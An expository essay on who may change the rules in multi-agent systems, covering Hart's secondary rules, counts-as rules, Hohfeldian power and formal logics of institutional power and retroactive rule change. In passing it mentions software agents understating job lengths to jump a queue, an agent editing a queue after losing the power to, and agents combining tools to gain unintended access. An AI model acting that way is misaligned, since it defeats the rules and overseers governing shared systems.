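# Who May Change the Rules in Institutions of Artificial Agents

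## Rules about changing rules

Many computer systems consist of several software agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence while they trade with each other, divide up work or share equipment. Explicit rules govern what these agents may do, and some of those rules determine who may change the others, and how. Philosophers of law and social institutions study the subject, as do computer scientists who write norms into groups of agents.

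Suppose six agents from different companies share one server under a first-come, first-served rule. Three of them mostly run short jobs and keep waiting behind long ones. They would finish sooner if the shortest job always went next, so one of them messages the group that this will be the rule from noon. Three agents start ordering their requests that way, two keep using order of arrival, and the sixth never receives the message. At noon a long job and a short job are both waiting, and the long one arrived earlier, so the agents disagree about which should run first.

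A message proposing a new queue order does not by itself change the rule about the queue. Nor does support from half the group, or one agent's ability to put the new order into effect by editing the scheduler. Any of these might be enough if the group had a further rule under which a message, a majority or an edit to the settings changes the queue. Without that rule, there are only agents behaving in two different ways. The further rule is of a different type from the rule about the queue, because it determines which changes are binding.

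### Hart's secondary rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of the difference between primary and secondary rules in chapter 5 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Primary rules require people to do or refrain from certain things, whether they wish to or not. "First come, first served" is a primary rule. Secondary rules are about primary rules. They let people introduce, change or drop primary rules by saying or doing some specified thing.

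To show why secondary rules matter, Hart imagined a society with no legislature, courts or officials, where only general social pressure upholds the rules. He thought a small community could live that way if kinship and shared belief held it together and its environment stayed stable. Otherwise, it would run into trouble. Members who disagreed about what the rules were would have no authoritative text or person to consult. Quarrels over whether somebody had broken a rule would drag on because nobody would have the standing to end them. The rules would also be static, because nobody would have the power to change them deliberately.

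The rules Hart called "static" still change, but only the way habits do. An optional practice becomes usual and then obligatory, or people punish a deviation severely, later tolerate it, and finally stop noticing it. The members cannot change a rule by deciding to. Hart also described a more drastic case, which he doubted any actual community had fully reached, where individuals cannot even vary the duties they owe one another. At the server, an agent at the head of the queue could not give its place to an agent in a hurry. Handing over a place changes who must wait for whom, and that is possible only if a rule allows it. For this reason Hart, citing the jurist Hans Kelsen, thought of a contract or a transfer of property as a small act of legislation by private persons.

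Each defect has its own remedy. A rule of recognition sets out how members can identify the group's rules, in the simplest case by consulting an authoritative list. A rule of change empowers a person or body to introduce and repeal rules, and may specify the procedure. A rule of adjudication empowers someone to make the final decision on whether a member has broken a rule. For the six agents, the remedies might be a server file listing the current rules, a provision that any four agents can replace an entry, and a human operator who decides whether a request jumped the queue. Recognition and change depend on each other here. If four votes can change the queue, then having passed by four votes must be one of the criteria for a valid rule, and the agent that missed the message needs some way to check. Hart observed that an official copy or certificate is usually sufficient proof.

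Hart's story is a fable, as *Why Law Might Emerge* (Gardner 2013) insists, though readers have often taken it for a history of law. Hart used the imagined society to show how the concepts fit together, and it did not matter to him whether any legal system ever arose this way. Gardner also notes that Hart's terminology shifts. Early in the chapter, secondary rules seem to be the ones that confer powers, but by the end the term covers all rules about other rules, including some that impose duties. A duty to notify all six agents of any new queue rule would be secondary in this wider sense, though it gives nobody the power to change anything.

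Gardner discusses a complaint that bears directly on artificial agents. Hart claimed only to describe law, but his fable seems to recommend it, because each new type of rule is introduced as the cure for a defect. The ability to change rules may not always be an improvement. Six agents with a fixed queue rule know what to expect, and no faction can rewrite it to the others' disadvantage. Hart's argument shows what a group lacks without a rule of change, but not that every group should have one, still less that the members should be the ones to use it.

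Rules of change also raise the question of where the power to make rules comes from. If a rule of change gives rule-makers their authority, somebody must have made that rule and had the authority to make it. Gardner follows this chain up to the constitution and asks why it should stop there. Hart ended the chain with custom, a practice that the officials themselves keep up and that nobody had to enact. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later mapped such chains as levels of rules. It is unclear whether a group of programs can have a custom in this sense. Usually somebody installed the scheduler and holds its password, and in practice the chain tends to end with that person.

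### Facts that exist because of rules

The queue rule can change without any change to the server's hardware. Philosophers describe this sort of change by distinguishing brute facts, which hold whatever institutions people have, from institutional facts, which exist only because an institution's rules make them so. *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange between the philosophers Barry Smith and John Searle, gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one. At the server, the time a request arrived is a brute fact, while its sender's position as next in line is an institutional fact.

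A constitutive rule, or counts-as rule, has the form "X counts as Y in context C". This formula is Searle's. In his usual example, a dollar bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Hindriks, in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, traces the idea back before Searle to Elizabeth Anscombe, who noted that sending someone a piece of paper amounts to sending a bill only where people buy and sell, and to John Rawls, who made the same point about stealing a base in baseball.

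Norms, by contrast, lay down what agents must, may or must not do, as in "release the server within ten minutes". In the sense relevant to artificial agents, an institution is a set of norms and constitutive rules that a group operates under, together with the roles they define. The queue is a small institution, with norms about order and release, a constitutive rule that a logged request counts as a place in line, and the role of scheduler. Sociologists generally use the word for something more substantial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* discusses governments, families, universities and legal systems.

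In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) objected to a proposal by Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala to replace constitutive rules with norms. They had reduced a simplified form of property to two strategies: use the land if you occupied it first, and keep off if the other party did. Searle replied that no right follows from these instructions. An owner does not have to use the land, and ownership consists of rights that the instructions leave out. Similarly, instructions telling each agent when to run on the server would produce an orderly queue, but no agent would hold a place that it could swap or give away.

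Morin, in *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, points out that nearly any rule fits the "counts as" formula. "Drive on the right", Searle's model of an ordinary regulative rule, becomes "not driving on the right counts as an infraction". Conversely, the rules of chess can be rewritten as instructions. Morin also argues that a rule gets its force from people taking it up, whatever its grammar. If he decides to call a key on his keyboard Jacqueline, the rule is well formed but has no social consequences. Hindriks accepts much of this, including that the distinction between regulative and constitutive rules is linguistic, but he maintains that constitutive rules make explicit something real, the conditions a thing must meet to have a given status.

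Whether constitutive rules are a separate kind of rule matters little for rule change. The counts-as formula is useful because it lets a designer specify exactly which act changes a rule. For example, among these six agents, four votes for a proposal count as replacing the old queue rule once the scheduler has announced the tally. The change is then an institutional fact like any other, and computer scientists call the standing to bring about such facts "institutional power". Morin's point about uptake is harder to dismiss, because the noon message was also well formed and two agents still carried on as before.

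### Agents that can break the rules

A single company running its own agents might be able to program them so that they cannot disobey the rules. This is much harder in an open agent system. Artikis and Sergot's *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* calls a system open when outsiders do not know how its members work internally, the members need not share any overall goal, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. (Other writers call a system open if agents can join and leave at will.) The paper's running example is a version of NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods over the internet. Members can break the rules by accident or by choice. For example, a merchant may oversell its goods, or a customer's payment order may fail to clear.

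The proposed queue rule would have this problem. Under shortest job first, an agent gains by understating how long its job will take, and the other agents cannot look inside it to check.

Open systems are also very unlike the close-knit, stable community that Hart thought could do without secondary rules. In the tutorial *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, Artikis and Pitt list the difficulties: members come and go, no single source holds all the knowledge, and agents that depend on each other also compete. Conditions change too quickly and too often for a human operator to step in each time. For example, many sensors in a network may fail, or members may learn to manipulate a ballot by voting strategically, and the old rules then serve the group badly. Artikis and Pitt conclude that such systems need agreed rules and "rules and procedures for changing rules and procedures".

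Engineers may have reason not to prevent a violation, even when they can make it impossible. Artikis and Pitt call this kind of prevention regimentation, and they regard it as not always desirable or practical. A server that cuts off every job at the ten-minute limit will sometimes kill one that needed twenty seconds more, and everybody will have waited for nothing. If the limit is a norm that an agent can break, the job finishes and the agent is penalized for the overrun. The penalties that Artikis and Pitt suggest for a resource-sharing group include low priority for the offender's later requests, a temporary loss of the power to make requests, and a ban.

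*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) treats norms as soft constraints, because a specification that simply rules out bad behaviour doesn't cover what to do when it happens anyway. It defines a normative multiagent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the explicit norms, and which specifies how, and how far, the agents can modify them. Boella and colleagues rejected an earlier definition partly because it left agents no control over the norms. Under their definition, every such system must address rule change, but how much power agents should have over the rules is left open. Artikis and Sergot give a strict answer for NetBill, in which the designers fix the rules beforehand and nothing alters them while the system runs.

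Rules about rules are called "meta-norms", but the term has another well-established meaning. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used it in a 1986 computer model of how norms survive. Punishing a cheat leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent does better by leaving the job to others, and the norm can die out. Axelrod's metanorm was a norm of punishing those who see a violation and let it pass. It strengthens the enforcement of a norm without changing its content. From here on, "meta-norm" means only a norm about norms, which includes norms about how to change them, such as "an agent must give a day's notice before proposing a new queue rule".

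### Who may change the rules?

So the six agents need a rule of change, and it has to give someone the power to change the rules. There are four main views about who should have that power.

Views differ on who should change the rules. One view is that authorities above the agents, such as the system's designers or operators, should make and revise the rules, and the agents should live under them. A second is that the agents who live under a rule should vote on whether to replace it. A third is that the agents should debate a change, which should take effect once its proponents have successfully defended it against objections. A fourth is that officers should make the changes, using authority that others have delegated to them and can take back.

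## Institutional power: why some acts change the rules and others do not

All four views assume that some acts change the rules and others do not, even when the acts look identical. If one of the six agents on the server posts "shortest job first from noon", the queue rule might change, but the same post from another agent might not change it. The first agent has institutional power, a concept from law that means the standing to create or change institutional facts by performing a specified act.

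### Hohfeld's legal power

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations, and he set out to separate them. A right in the narrow sense corresponds to someone else's duty. If Ann has a right to payment from Ben, Ben has a duty to pay her. A power corresponds to a liability. Ann has a power over Ben if she can change his legal relations by her own act. Ben's liability is his exposure to that change and implies no blame. When a shopkeeper offers Ann a bicycle for 100 euros, she gains a power, because by accepting she puts the shopkeeper under a duty to hand it over. If Ann has no power over someone, Hohfeld says she has a "disability" and the other person has an "immunity".

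The terms "power", "liability" and "immunity" fit rules of change well. If any four of the six agents can vote to replace an entry in the server's rulebook, those four hold a power together, and all six have a liability because the change may give them new duties. If the rulebook also guarantees each agent an hour of computing a day, and no vote can change that entry, every agent has an immunity against losing that hour.

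Taken literally, "the ability to alter legal relations" covers too much. A thief alters legal relations by acquiring a duty to return the goods, but nobody thinks the law has empowered the thief to do so. Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, use Boer's distinction between acts that have institutional consequences, whatever the agent intended, and the narrower group of acts that an agent performs in order to bring those consequences about. Queue-jumping that incurs a penalty belongs only to the wider group. Intention is an imperfect test, though, since an agent that votes by mistake has usually still voted.

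### The logic of Jones and Sergot

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996) expresses institutional power in a formal logic, and most later formal work builds on it. The paper turns Searle's "X counts as Y in context C" into a connective between two descriptions, where A ⇒ₛ B means that A counts as B in institution s. The subscript is needed because a raised hand may count as a bid in an auction room and as a greeting outside it.

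The letters A and B describe states of affairs and leave out who produced them. Jones and Sergot therefore combined the connective with an operator from the logic of action. Eₓ A means that agent x brings it about that A. The operator describes success: if x brings it about that A, then A is the case. Together the two give the form

Eₓ A ⇒ₛ Eₓ B

which expresses x's power, in s, to produce B by producing A. If A is "a hand goes up" and B is "there is a bid", the formula makes x a bidder. The formula may hold for x and fail for y, even if y raises a hand in exactly the same way. (In their marriage example the institution itself appears as the agent on the right-hand side: the celebrant's words count as a means by which s sees to it that the couple is married.)

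Governatori and Rotolo's *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency* adds an operator for trying, Hₓ A. Every success is also an attempt, but an attempt may fail, and whether an attempted bid succeeds depends on the auction's constitutive rules. Their *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency* treats proclamations the same way. An agent that proclaims a new rule has only attempted to make one. The noon message on the server was such a proclamation, and no counts-as rule gave it effect.

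The connective obeys a small set of principles:

- Logically equivalent descriptions can replace each other on either side.
- If A counts as B, and A counts as C, then A counts as B-and-C.
- If A counts as C, and B counts as C, then A-or-B counts as C.
- If A counts as B, and B counts as C, then A counts as C.

A second operator, Dₛ, marks what holds as far as the institution is concerned, and two further principles connect it to ⇒ₛ. If A ⇒ₛ B, then "if A then B" is a constraint of the institution, written Dₛ(A → B). If A ⇒ₛ B and A is true, then A also holds for the institution, written Dₛ A.

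These principles are enough to derive a rule change. Let V be "the scheduler announces four votes for the new order" and Q be "the new order is the rule", and suppose that V ⇒ₛ Q. When the scheduler makes the announcement, V is true. The second principle then gives Dₛ V, and the first gives Dₛ(V → Q). Since the logic of Dₛ allows ordinary inference inside the operator, Dₛ Q follows, which means the new order is the rule as far as the institution is concerned. The derivation does not establish Q itself, outside the operator, or anything about behaviour. Two agents may still queue by order of arrival, although doing so now breaks a rule.

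Jones and Sergot also designed their logic to block two inferences. The first is from "A counts as B" to "A counts as B-or-C". If this were allowed, in an example Sileno and colleagues recount, a celebrant's words would count as a means of guaranteeing that either the couple is married or Nixon is impeached. The second is from "A counts as C" to "A-and-B counts as C". Suppose x has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual, and y persuades x to perform it. "y got x to perform the ritual" includes the fact that x performed it and adds y's part. If adding detail preserved the "counts as" relation, y's persuasion would count as marrying the couple too. Similarly, an agent that persuades four others to vote for a new queue rule has caused the change without having the power to make it.

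Other logicians have questioned parts of this. Under the 1996 rules, if Dₛ applies to "somebody has made a bid", it also applies to "somebody has made a bid or drunk some water". Governatori and Rotolo reject this because they use Dₛ only for institutional facts, whereas Jones and Sergot used it for every constraint operating in the institution. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, note disagreement over whether counts-as should form chains, and their own logic does not require such chains.

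Exceptions are a more practical difficulty. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a raised hand that counts as a bid, but not when the bidder also scratches his head. In Jones and Sergot's logic, it does not follow that raising-and-scratching counts as bidding. But if the plain rule about raised hands is in place and a hand is up, the derivation above still produces a bid, even if the bidder is scratching his head. Governatori and Rotolo instead use defeasible logic, where a stronger rule can override a weaker one. One rule could make four votes count as a change, and a stronger one could block this when an agent voted under threat. A conclusion then holds only if each applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. Computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, so agents could check the validity of a change while the system runs.

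### Power without permission, and ability without power

Suppose a university has a rule that a head of department's signature on a purchase order commits the university to pay. In March the dean tells one head to buy nothing before the new financial year, but the head signs an order for a microscope anyway. The order is valid because the head had the power to place it, so the university owes the supplier the money. The dean can still discipline the head, who did not have permission to use that power.

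Suppose a doctoral student signs an identical form. Nobody has forbidden students to write on order forms, so the student had permission, which here means the absence of a prohibition. The university still owes nothing, because a student's signature does not count as an order. (Some legal systems would hold the university to the order if it had let the student appear to be authorised, in which case its real counts-as rule is wider than its written one.) If the purchasing system is down for a week, the head may have both power and permission but be physically unable to place an order.

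eFLINT, a language for writing norms that software can execute, keeps these notions apart by design. As *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains, lacking a permission does not necessarily mean lacking a power. The language also follows Hohfeld in linking every power to two parties, one who exercises it and one who receives its effects.

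*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between power and physical ability. In its example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell, and a creditor may seize the goods if the broker goes bankrupt. The paper models events as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places and an action is possible only when the right tokens are present. A separate list records who currently holds which powers and duties. An agent has the ability to act when the net allows the action and assigns it to that agent, and has the power to act when the list contains the matching entry.

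The two records come to differ even if nobody misbehaves. After the broker sells the goods, the power to sell them stays on the list, though there is nothing left to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt before selling, the power comes off the list, but the goods are still in the shop and the broker can still sell them. If the creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell, the broker has a duty that nobody could carry out.

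Marino and colleagues prove that the two main faults need different repairs. In their model, the list does not affect what the net allows, so removing a physical ability that no power supports requires a change to the net. Retiring a power that nobody can use any more requires a change to the list. Suppose a vote strips one agent on the server of the right to edit the queue, but the agent still has the scheduler's password. The agent has lost the power, but it can still edit the queue until someone changes the password.

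Granting the agent the power it lacks would also remove the mismatch. Marino and colleagues rule this out unless there is an independent reason to do so, because it may only legalise a design flaw. They cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a sign that agents authorised to use certain tools can combine them to get access that the designers never intended.

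### Rival readings of "counts as"

Jones and Sergot took the connective as basic and specified its logic. Other researchers have tried to explain what it means, and their explanations lead to different accounts of what a rule change is.

One proposal is that "counts as" simply classifies. *Counts-as: Classification or Constitution?*, a 2006 paper by Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum, contrasts this with a constitutive reading. In the simplest classificatory reading, A counts as B in context c when every A-situation in that context is also a B-situation. Herzig and colleagues explain that this is too broad, because everything would then count as any logical truth. Grossi and colleagues therefore added the condition that "if A then B" must not hold universally. Their constitutive reading also requires the rule to belong to the set of rules that defines the context.

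Sileno and colleagues illustrate the distinction with vehicles. A legal system has a constitutive rule that conveyances transporting people or goods count as vehicles. Bicycles are such conveyances everywhere, which is an ordinary classification. Bicycles therefore count as vehicles in that legal system, although perhaps nobody ever enacted this. A legislature that wants to allow bicycles back into a park closed to vehicles can't just repeal this conclusion, since it would still follow from the other two statements. It has to amend the definition or add an exception.

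The simplest classificatory reading accepts both inferences that Jones and Sergot blocked. If every situation in which x performs the ritual is one in which the couple is married, then so is every situation in which y persuades x to perform it. This is harmless as a way of sorting situations, but it does not identify whose act married the couple, so a theory of power needs something more.

Changing how an institution classifies events is a less obvious way to change its rules. Grossi, Dignum and Meyer (2007), in *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures*, consider web services whose rules forbid discriminating by citizenship. A program has no instruction called "discriminate", so the designer must define the word in terms of concrete events. In their example, sending message 33 counts as accepting a request and sending message 38 counts as rejecting it, while accepting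 Dutch requesters and rejecting everyone else counts as discriminating. Sending message 33 to Dutch requesters and 38 to everyone else therefore breaks the rule. Editing only these definitions produces a different institution, even though the wording of the prohibition stays the same.

The definitions cannot be arbitrary. If paying ten euros counted as discriminating, the rules would imply that paying gets a Dutch requester accepted and any other requester rejected, which makes no sense. Within such limits, whoever writes the definitions helps make the rules. For example, under "shortest job first", an agent that decides whether "short" refers to declared or measured running time can change who goes next without a vote on the queue rule.

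Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre proposed treating the whole normative system as if it were an agent with beliefs and goals. They borrowed the method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means describing something as if it had a mind because this helps to predict or explain it. The system's goals are its regulative norms, such as the requirement to release the server within ten minutes. Its beliefs are its constitutive rules, which turn brute facts into institutional ones. To find out what the agents must do, one applies the constitutive rules to the facts, then applies the regulative norms to the results. Legislators are agents whose acts change the system's beliefs or goals.

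This makes a rule change resemble an agent changing its mind, and it lets Boella and van der Torre use one formal method for both types of rule. However, the metaphor does not explain which acts can change the rules. People revise their beliefs in response to evidence, but a legal system's rules change in response to certain acts by certain people. In this theory, a further constitutive rule specifies which acts and which people, and that rule is another belief of the same imagined agent.

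Herzig and colleagues gave the counts-as connective a dynamic reading. Their model is a database of facts, each true or false, and actions switch these facts on or off. Agents can directly switch only physical facts. Institutional facts change through counts-as rules, which link a physical switch made by an agent in a particular role to an institutional one. In their example, two farmers draw on three water basins, one of which supplies a town with drinking water. When the local policeman puts up a sign at a basin, this counts as withdrawing the farmers' permission to pump there. If a farmer put up an identical sign, the same physical fact would change, but nobody's permission would change.

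Roles and permissions are facts in this database, so agents can change them. Herzig and colleagues define an agent's institutional power as what the agent can achieve in the database by acting, so a policeman who can't reach the basin lacks the power to close it. Marino and colleagues would say that the policeman has a power he cannot use. The more important limit is that the counts-as rules never change. Herzig and colleagues leave creating and cancelling them to future work. Their model can therefore represent a new policeman gaining the power to withdraw permissions, but it cannot move that power from the role of policeman to a different role.

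Sileno and colleagues doubt that any single connective can represent "counts as". "Bicycles count as vehicles" describes a standing relation, while "raising a hand counts as bidding" describes an event that changes something. They argue that neither logical implication nor causation captures both, and propose supervenience instead, meaning that institutional facts depend on brute facts without being caused by them and belong to a different level of description. The distinction between events and standing relations is useful for rule change because the vote is an event, while the rule that makes four votes enough is a standing relation.

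### Could power be a permission to make norms?

A simpler theory does without power as a separate concept. On this theory, a norm of competence (the lawyers' term for a norm that confers a power) is a permission to create other norms. Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the logic of norms, treated such norms as higher-order permissions. If he was right, a designer would need to specify only what agents must, may and must not do.

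The purchase order is a counterexample. The dean forbade the head to sign, so on this theory the head had no power and the order should not bind. A defender could answer that the law of contract permitted the order while a separate set of rules, the university's internal instructions, forbade it. That works for the university, but a single set of rules can also forbid an act and make it effective. Suppose the server's rules make any four votes sufficient to change the queue, require a day's notice of any vote, and fine agents that vote without notice. If four agents vote without notice, the queue changes and each pays the fine.

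Another problem with the permission theory is that a permission to create norms presupposes that norms can be created. Permitting an agent to castle in draughts is useless, because no rule of draughts defines castling. Likewise, a permission to amend the queue rule makes sense only if a constitutive rule determines what counts as amending it.

The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, in *On Norms of Competence* (1992), asks what happens when someone fails to follow a power-conferring norm. Breaking a norm of conduct is an offence that may bring punishment, whereas an act that fails to meet the conditions of a constitutive rule is void. For example, a will with too few witnesses is invalid, but the person who signed it has committed no offence. Herzig and colleagues side with those who refuse to reduce power-conferring norms to norms of conduct, and express them as counts-as rules.

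A different reduction can account for the purchase order. It replaces the power with conditional duties, such as the university's duty to pay if the head signs. The Danish jurist Alf Ross defended a similar view using an invented island tribe. Anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. Ross argued that the word refers to nothing and that one could connect eating directly to purification. Terms such as "ownership" and "claim" likewise serve to reduce the number of rules. If there are ten ways of acquiring something and ten consequences of having it, connecting each way to each consequence takes a hundred rules, while connecting them through a middle term takes twenty.

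A purchase order can be described without Ross's shortcut, though less conveniently. A rule of change is harder to rewrite without it, because nobody can list in advance the duties that future votes will create. The best one could do is "if four agents vote for a rule, everyone must follow it", which already depends on a notion of voting for a rule. Corrado Roversi raises another objection, about the purpose of an institution. Suppose four agents pass and repeal a queue rule every few seconds, breaking no norm, and the other two protest that this isn't what voting is for. Roversi argues that regulative rules plus a vocabulary cannot explain such protests, because the protests are reactions to the purpose of a normative entity.

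### Void, or valid but punishable?

Suppose three agents, one short of the required four, vote to adopt "shortest job first", and the scheduler announces that the rule has changed. Under Jones and Sergot's logic, no counts-as rule applies, so nothing makes the new order binding. But this doesn't prove that the change failed, because a counts-as rule gives only a sufficient condition, and the same result might be derivable another way. Defeasible logic is more informative because it has a separate label for conclusions that a complete search has shown to be underivable. An agent that doubted the announcement could therefore use it to establish that the old queue rule still stood.

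On the classificatory reading, the vote only resembled an amendment, but it can still be punished. Grossi and colleagues represent a prohibition by stating that every act of the forbidden type leads to a state of violation, and one act can belong to several types. Four votes without notice can therefore be both an amendment and a violation, while three votes can be a violation without being an amendment. In Boella and van der Torre's terms, four votes without notice change the system's beliefs or goals while going against one of its existing goals, whereas three votes change neither its beliefs nor its goals.

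Similarly, in the dynamic logic of Herzig and colleagues, an act by an agent in the wrong role changes physical facts but not institutional ones. The logic does not cover whether an amendment to a counts-as rule is valid or void, because it treats such rules as fixed. Marino and colleagues leave the question open on purpose. In their model, every action triggers the listed updates to powers and duties no matter who performs it, and a separate test checks whether the agent had the power to act. A system built directly on that model would let an unauthorised edit take effect and then flag it.

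Bulygin distinguishes offences, which people commit by breaking norms, from nullities, which result from not meeting the conditions of a constitutive rule, but not everyone accepts this division. Roversi (2019) discusses the "heresy" that all constitutive rules can be broken because they are also prescriptive. On that view, if three agents declare a rule changed without meeting the threshold, they fail to change it and also do something wrong. The second claim seems right if they knew the threshold, but less so if they miscounted.

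Where designers have a choice, both options have drawbacks. If defective amendments are void, they can't alter the rulebook, but every agent must be able to tell a defective change from a good one, and an agent that guesses wrong will follow a rule that doesn't exist. If defective amendments are valid but punishable, agents can rely on the current rulebook, as the supplier could rely on the head's signature. But a faction may decide that the new rule is worth the fine. It may even use the same vote to abolish the fine, so the penalty deters nobody unless the faction cannot change the rule that imposes it. An act that was valid when performed can also be undone later. In an example from King, Dignum and Jonker, a monarch validly orders all fences painted white, and a parliament later undoes the order by retroactively repealing the monarch's power to make laws.

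## When a rule change is valid, including changes that reach into the past

The monarch's order to paint all fences white was valid until parliament retroactively repealed the power to issue it. Jones and Sergot's logic has no dates, so it cannot represent this case. Anyone checking a rule change needs to know when it was made, which rules of change were in force then, and whether somebody has since changed those rules retroactively.

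### A circle in the rules of change

*When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) gives a definition of validity that includes dates. Validity is hard to define mainly because the rules of change determine which changes are valid, and valid changes can alter those rules. For example, a government may vote for a law that redefines who counts as the government.

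Suppose the six agents on the server have a rule that lets agents with unpaid accounts vote. Four agents, three of them with unpaid accounts, vote to repeal this rule, effective last week. If the repeal succeeds, those three had no right to vote on it, so it did not get enough votes. But if it did not get enough votes, the rule still stands, all four were entitled to vote, and the repeal should have succeeded.

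King and colleagues solve this by requiring a change to be valid both under the rules as they stood and in the history that results from applying it. The backdated vote passes the first test but fails the second, so the entry stays in the rulebook. The same vote would pass both if it took effect tomorrow, because the three agents would still have their votes today.

### The parts of the model

The model describes an institution as a tuple ⟨E, F, C, G, Δ⟩:

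- E is the set of events. Some are observable, like a raised hand, and others are institutional, like a motion passing.
- F is the set of facts that can hold at one time and not at another, like Ada's duty to pay tax.
- C, the consequence function, gives the facts that an event starts or ends in a given context.
- G, the event-generation function, gives the further events that an event counts as in a given context. Four raised hands may count as a motion passing.
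- Δ is the initial state, meaning the facts that hold at the outset.

King and colleagues extended InstAL, an earlier language for describing institutions whose rules never change, by adding facts and events that concern the rules themselves. Each rule has an identifier and takes effect only in states where the fact active(id) holds. The event mod(op, id, t) switches a rule on or off from time t, which can be before or after the vote.

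A rule of change is a counts-as rule that produces a modification event. For example, the government's vote to activate a rule from time t counts as mod(act, id, t). Rules of change have identifiers too, so agents can switch them off in the same way. One limitation of this design is that C and G must contain every rule that anybody will ever activate, so legislators in the model can only choose from a list that the modeller wrote beforehand.

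### Backdating a fence rule

Each rule change moves the institution to a new version, which is a complete timeline that begins from the same initial state as all the others. If parliament adds a rule on Wednesday with effect from Monday, the rule is in force on Monday in the new version, while Monday in the old version stays unchanged. The model records which version is current at each time.

King and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the only active rule at first lets the government change rules with effect from any date. Somebody builds a fence. Later the government votes for a rule, effective from time 0, that building a fence creates a duty to paint it.

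| State | What happens next | In force in version zero | In force in version one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | government's power | government's power |
| 1 | a fence goes up | government's power | government's power, fence rule |
| 2 | nothing | government's power | government's power, fence rule, duty to paint |
| 3 | the government votes | government's power | government's power, fence rule, duty to paint |

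(In the paper the fence goes up at time 0. Under its definitions, though, a rule activated from time 0 becomes active only in state 1, too late to apply to that fence, so here the fence goes up one step later.)

Under version zero, nothing follows from building the fence. The vote makes version one current, and under that version building the same fence creates a duty to paint. The second column is the same for both versions because a rule change can alter only what people's acts counted as, not what they observably did.

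State 1 of version one depends on a vote that comes two steps later, so nobody can compute the new timeline just by working forwards. King and colleagues start with an empty history, build all the versions from it, and then rebuild them using the rule changes that turned up. They repeat this until a pass returns the same history that went into it. In the fence example, the vote turns up in the first pass, the second pass builds version one with the fence rule in force, and the third changes nothing.

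### Blocking backdated offences

Counts-as rules in the model can have conditions that refer to other versions, which makes it possible to protect people from backdated rules. Suppose the government's votes should count only if they don't turn Ada into a criminal retroactively. The condition on the rule of change is:

PaS(P → (PrV(¬crim(ada)) → ¬crim(ada)))

PaS means "in every past state". P is true of a state if its time is earlier than the moment its version became current, so P holds in the part of the past that the new version rewrites. PrV means "at the same time in the previous version". The condition therefore requires that Ada is not a criminal at any time in the rewritten past when she was not one in the previous version.

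If the condition protected fence owners from backdated duties in the same way, the fence vote would fail. At time 2, the owner has a duty in version one but none in version zero. The condition would therefore be false in the history that the vote would create, so the vote would not count in that history and the fence rule would never come into force.

King and colleagues tried this on a simplified history of British tax law. A UK resident belongs to a partnership in Jersey. The original rule taxes UK residents on partnerships anywhere, so the person owes tax in the first month of the tax year. After a court challenge, the government replaces the rule, from the start, with one that covers only partnerships in the UK, so in the new version the person never owed tax. The government then brings the wider tax back, but for past periods it applies only to people who already owed the tax in the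 previous version. The person still owes nothing for the first year, but owes tax when the next tax year begins. Finally, the government restores the original rule from the start, and the person again owes tax for the first year.

In a second run of the same events, a condition modelled on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights blocks changes that impose the duty retroactively. (Article 7 concerns criminal offences, and owing tax is not one, so the case illustrates the mechanism better than it does European law.) The first two replacements succeed as before. The last one consists of two modifications, switching off the current tax rule and switching on the original. Switching off the current rule succeeds because it harms nobody retroactively, but switching on the original fails, so the government ends up with no tax rule.

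King and colleagues report this result without treating it as a problem, but a designer should. A legislature that replaces one rule with another normally wants to both remove the old rule and add the new one, or do neither. The six agents could lose their queue rule in the same way if a vote to replace it passed the test for removing the old rule but not the test for adding the new one. To prevent this, they would need a rule of change that treats a replacement as a single act.

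### Changes that remove their own basis

In another case study, a parliament can switch rules on and off by majority vote, with effect from any date. It votes to switch off, from the start, the rule that lets it switch rules off. If this worked, parliament would have lacked the power to do it, so in the new version the change doesn't happen and parliament keeps its power.

The model reaches this outcome by treating modifications differently from other events. If an active rule makes a raised hand count as a bid, the bid must occur, but if an active rule makes a vote count as a modification, the modification may or may not occur in the current version. This avoids the puzzle about unpaid accounts, where the failed vote "should have succeeded".

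Since modifications are optional, several histories can fit the same events. In a small example, Ada alone may change the rules and votes to activate a new one, and three histories are consistent with this. In the first, no change takes place. In the second, the change occurs in version zero but does not carry over into version one, so it has no effect. In the third, the change occurs in both versions and the new rule comes into force. To select the third, King and colleagues compare histories at the earliest point where they differ and prefer a history if its modifications at that point include all of the other's and at least one more. A change is legal if it occurs in at least one history to which no other is preferred.

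King and colleagues prove that such a history always exists. The proof is simple because a history with no changes is always available, so the choice of history depends mostly on the preference ordering. The ordering doesn't always produce one answer, however. Suppose a monarch and a parliament can both repeal rules, and at the same moment each repeals the other's power of repeal from the start. Either repeal can stand, but not both. Each occurs in one of two equally good histories, so both repeals are legal under the definition. To know who is in charge, agents would need a tie-breaker, such as the order in which the server received the two messages.

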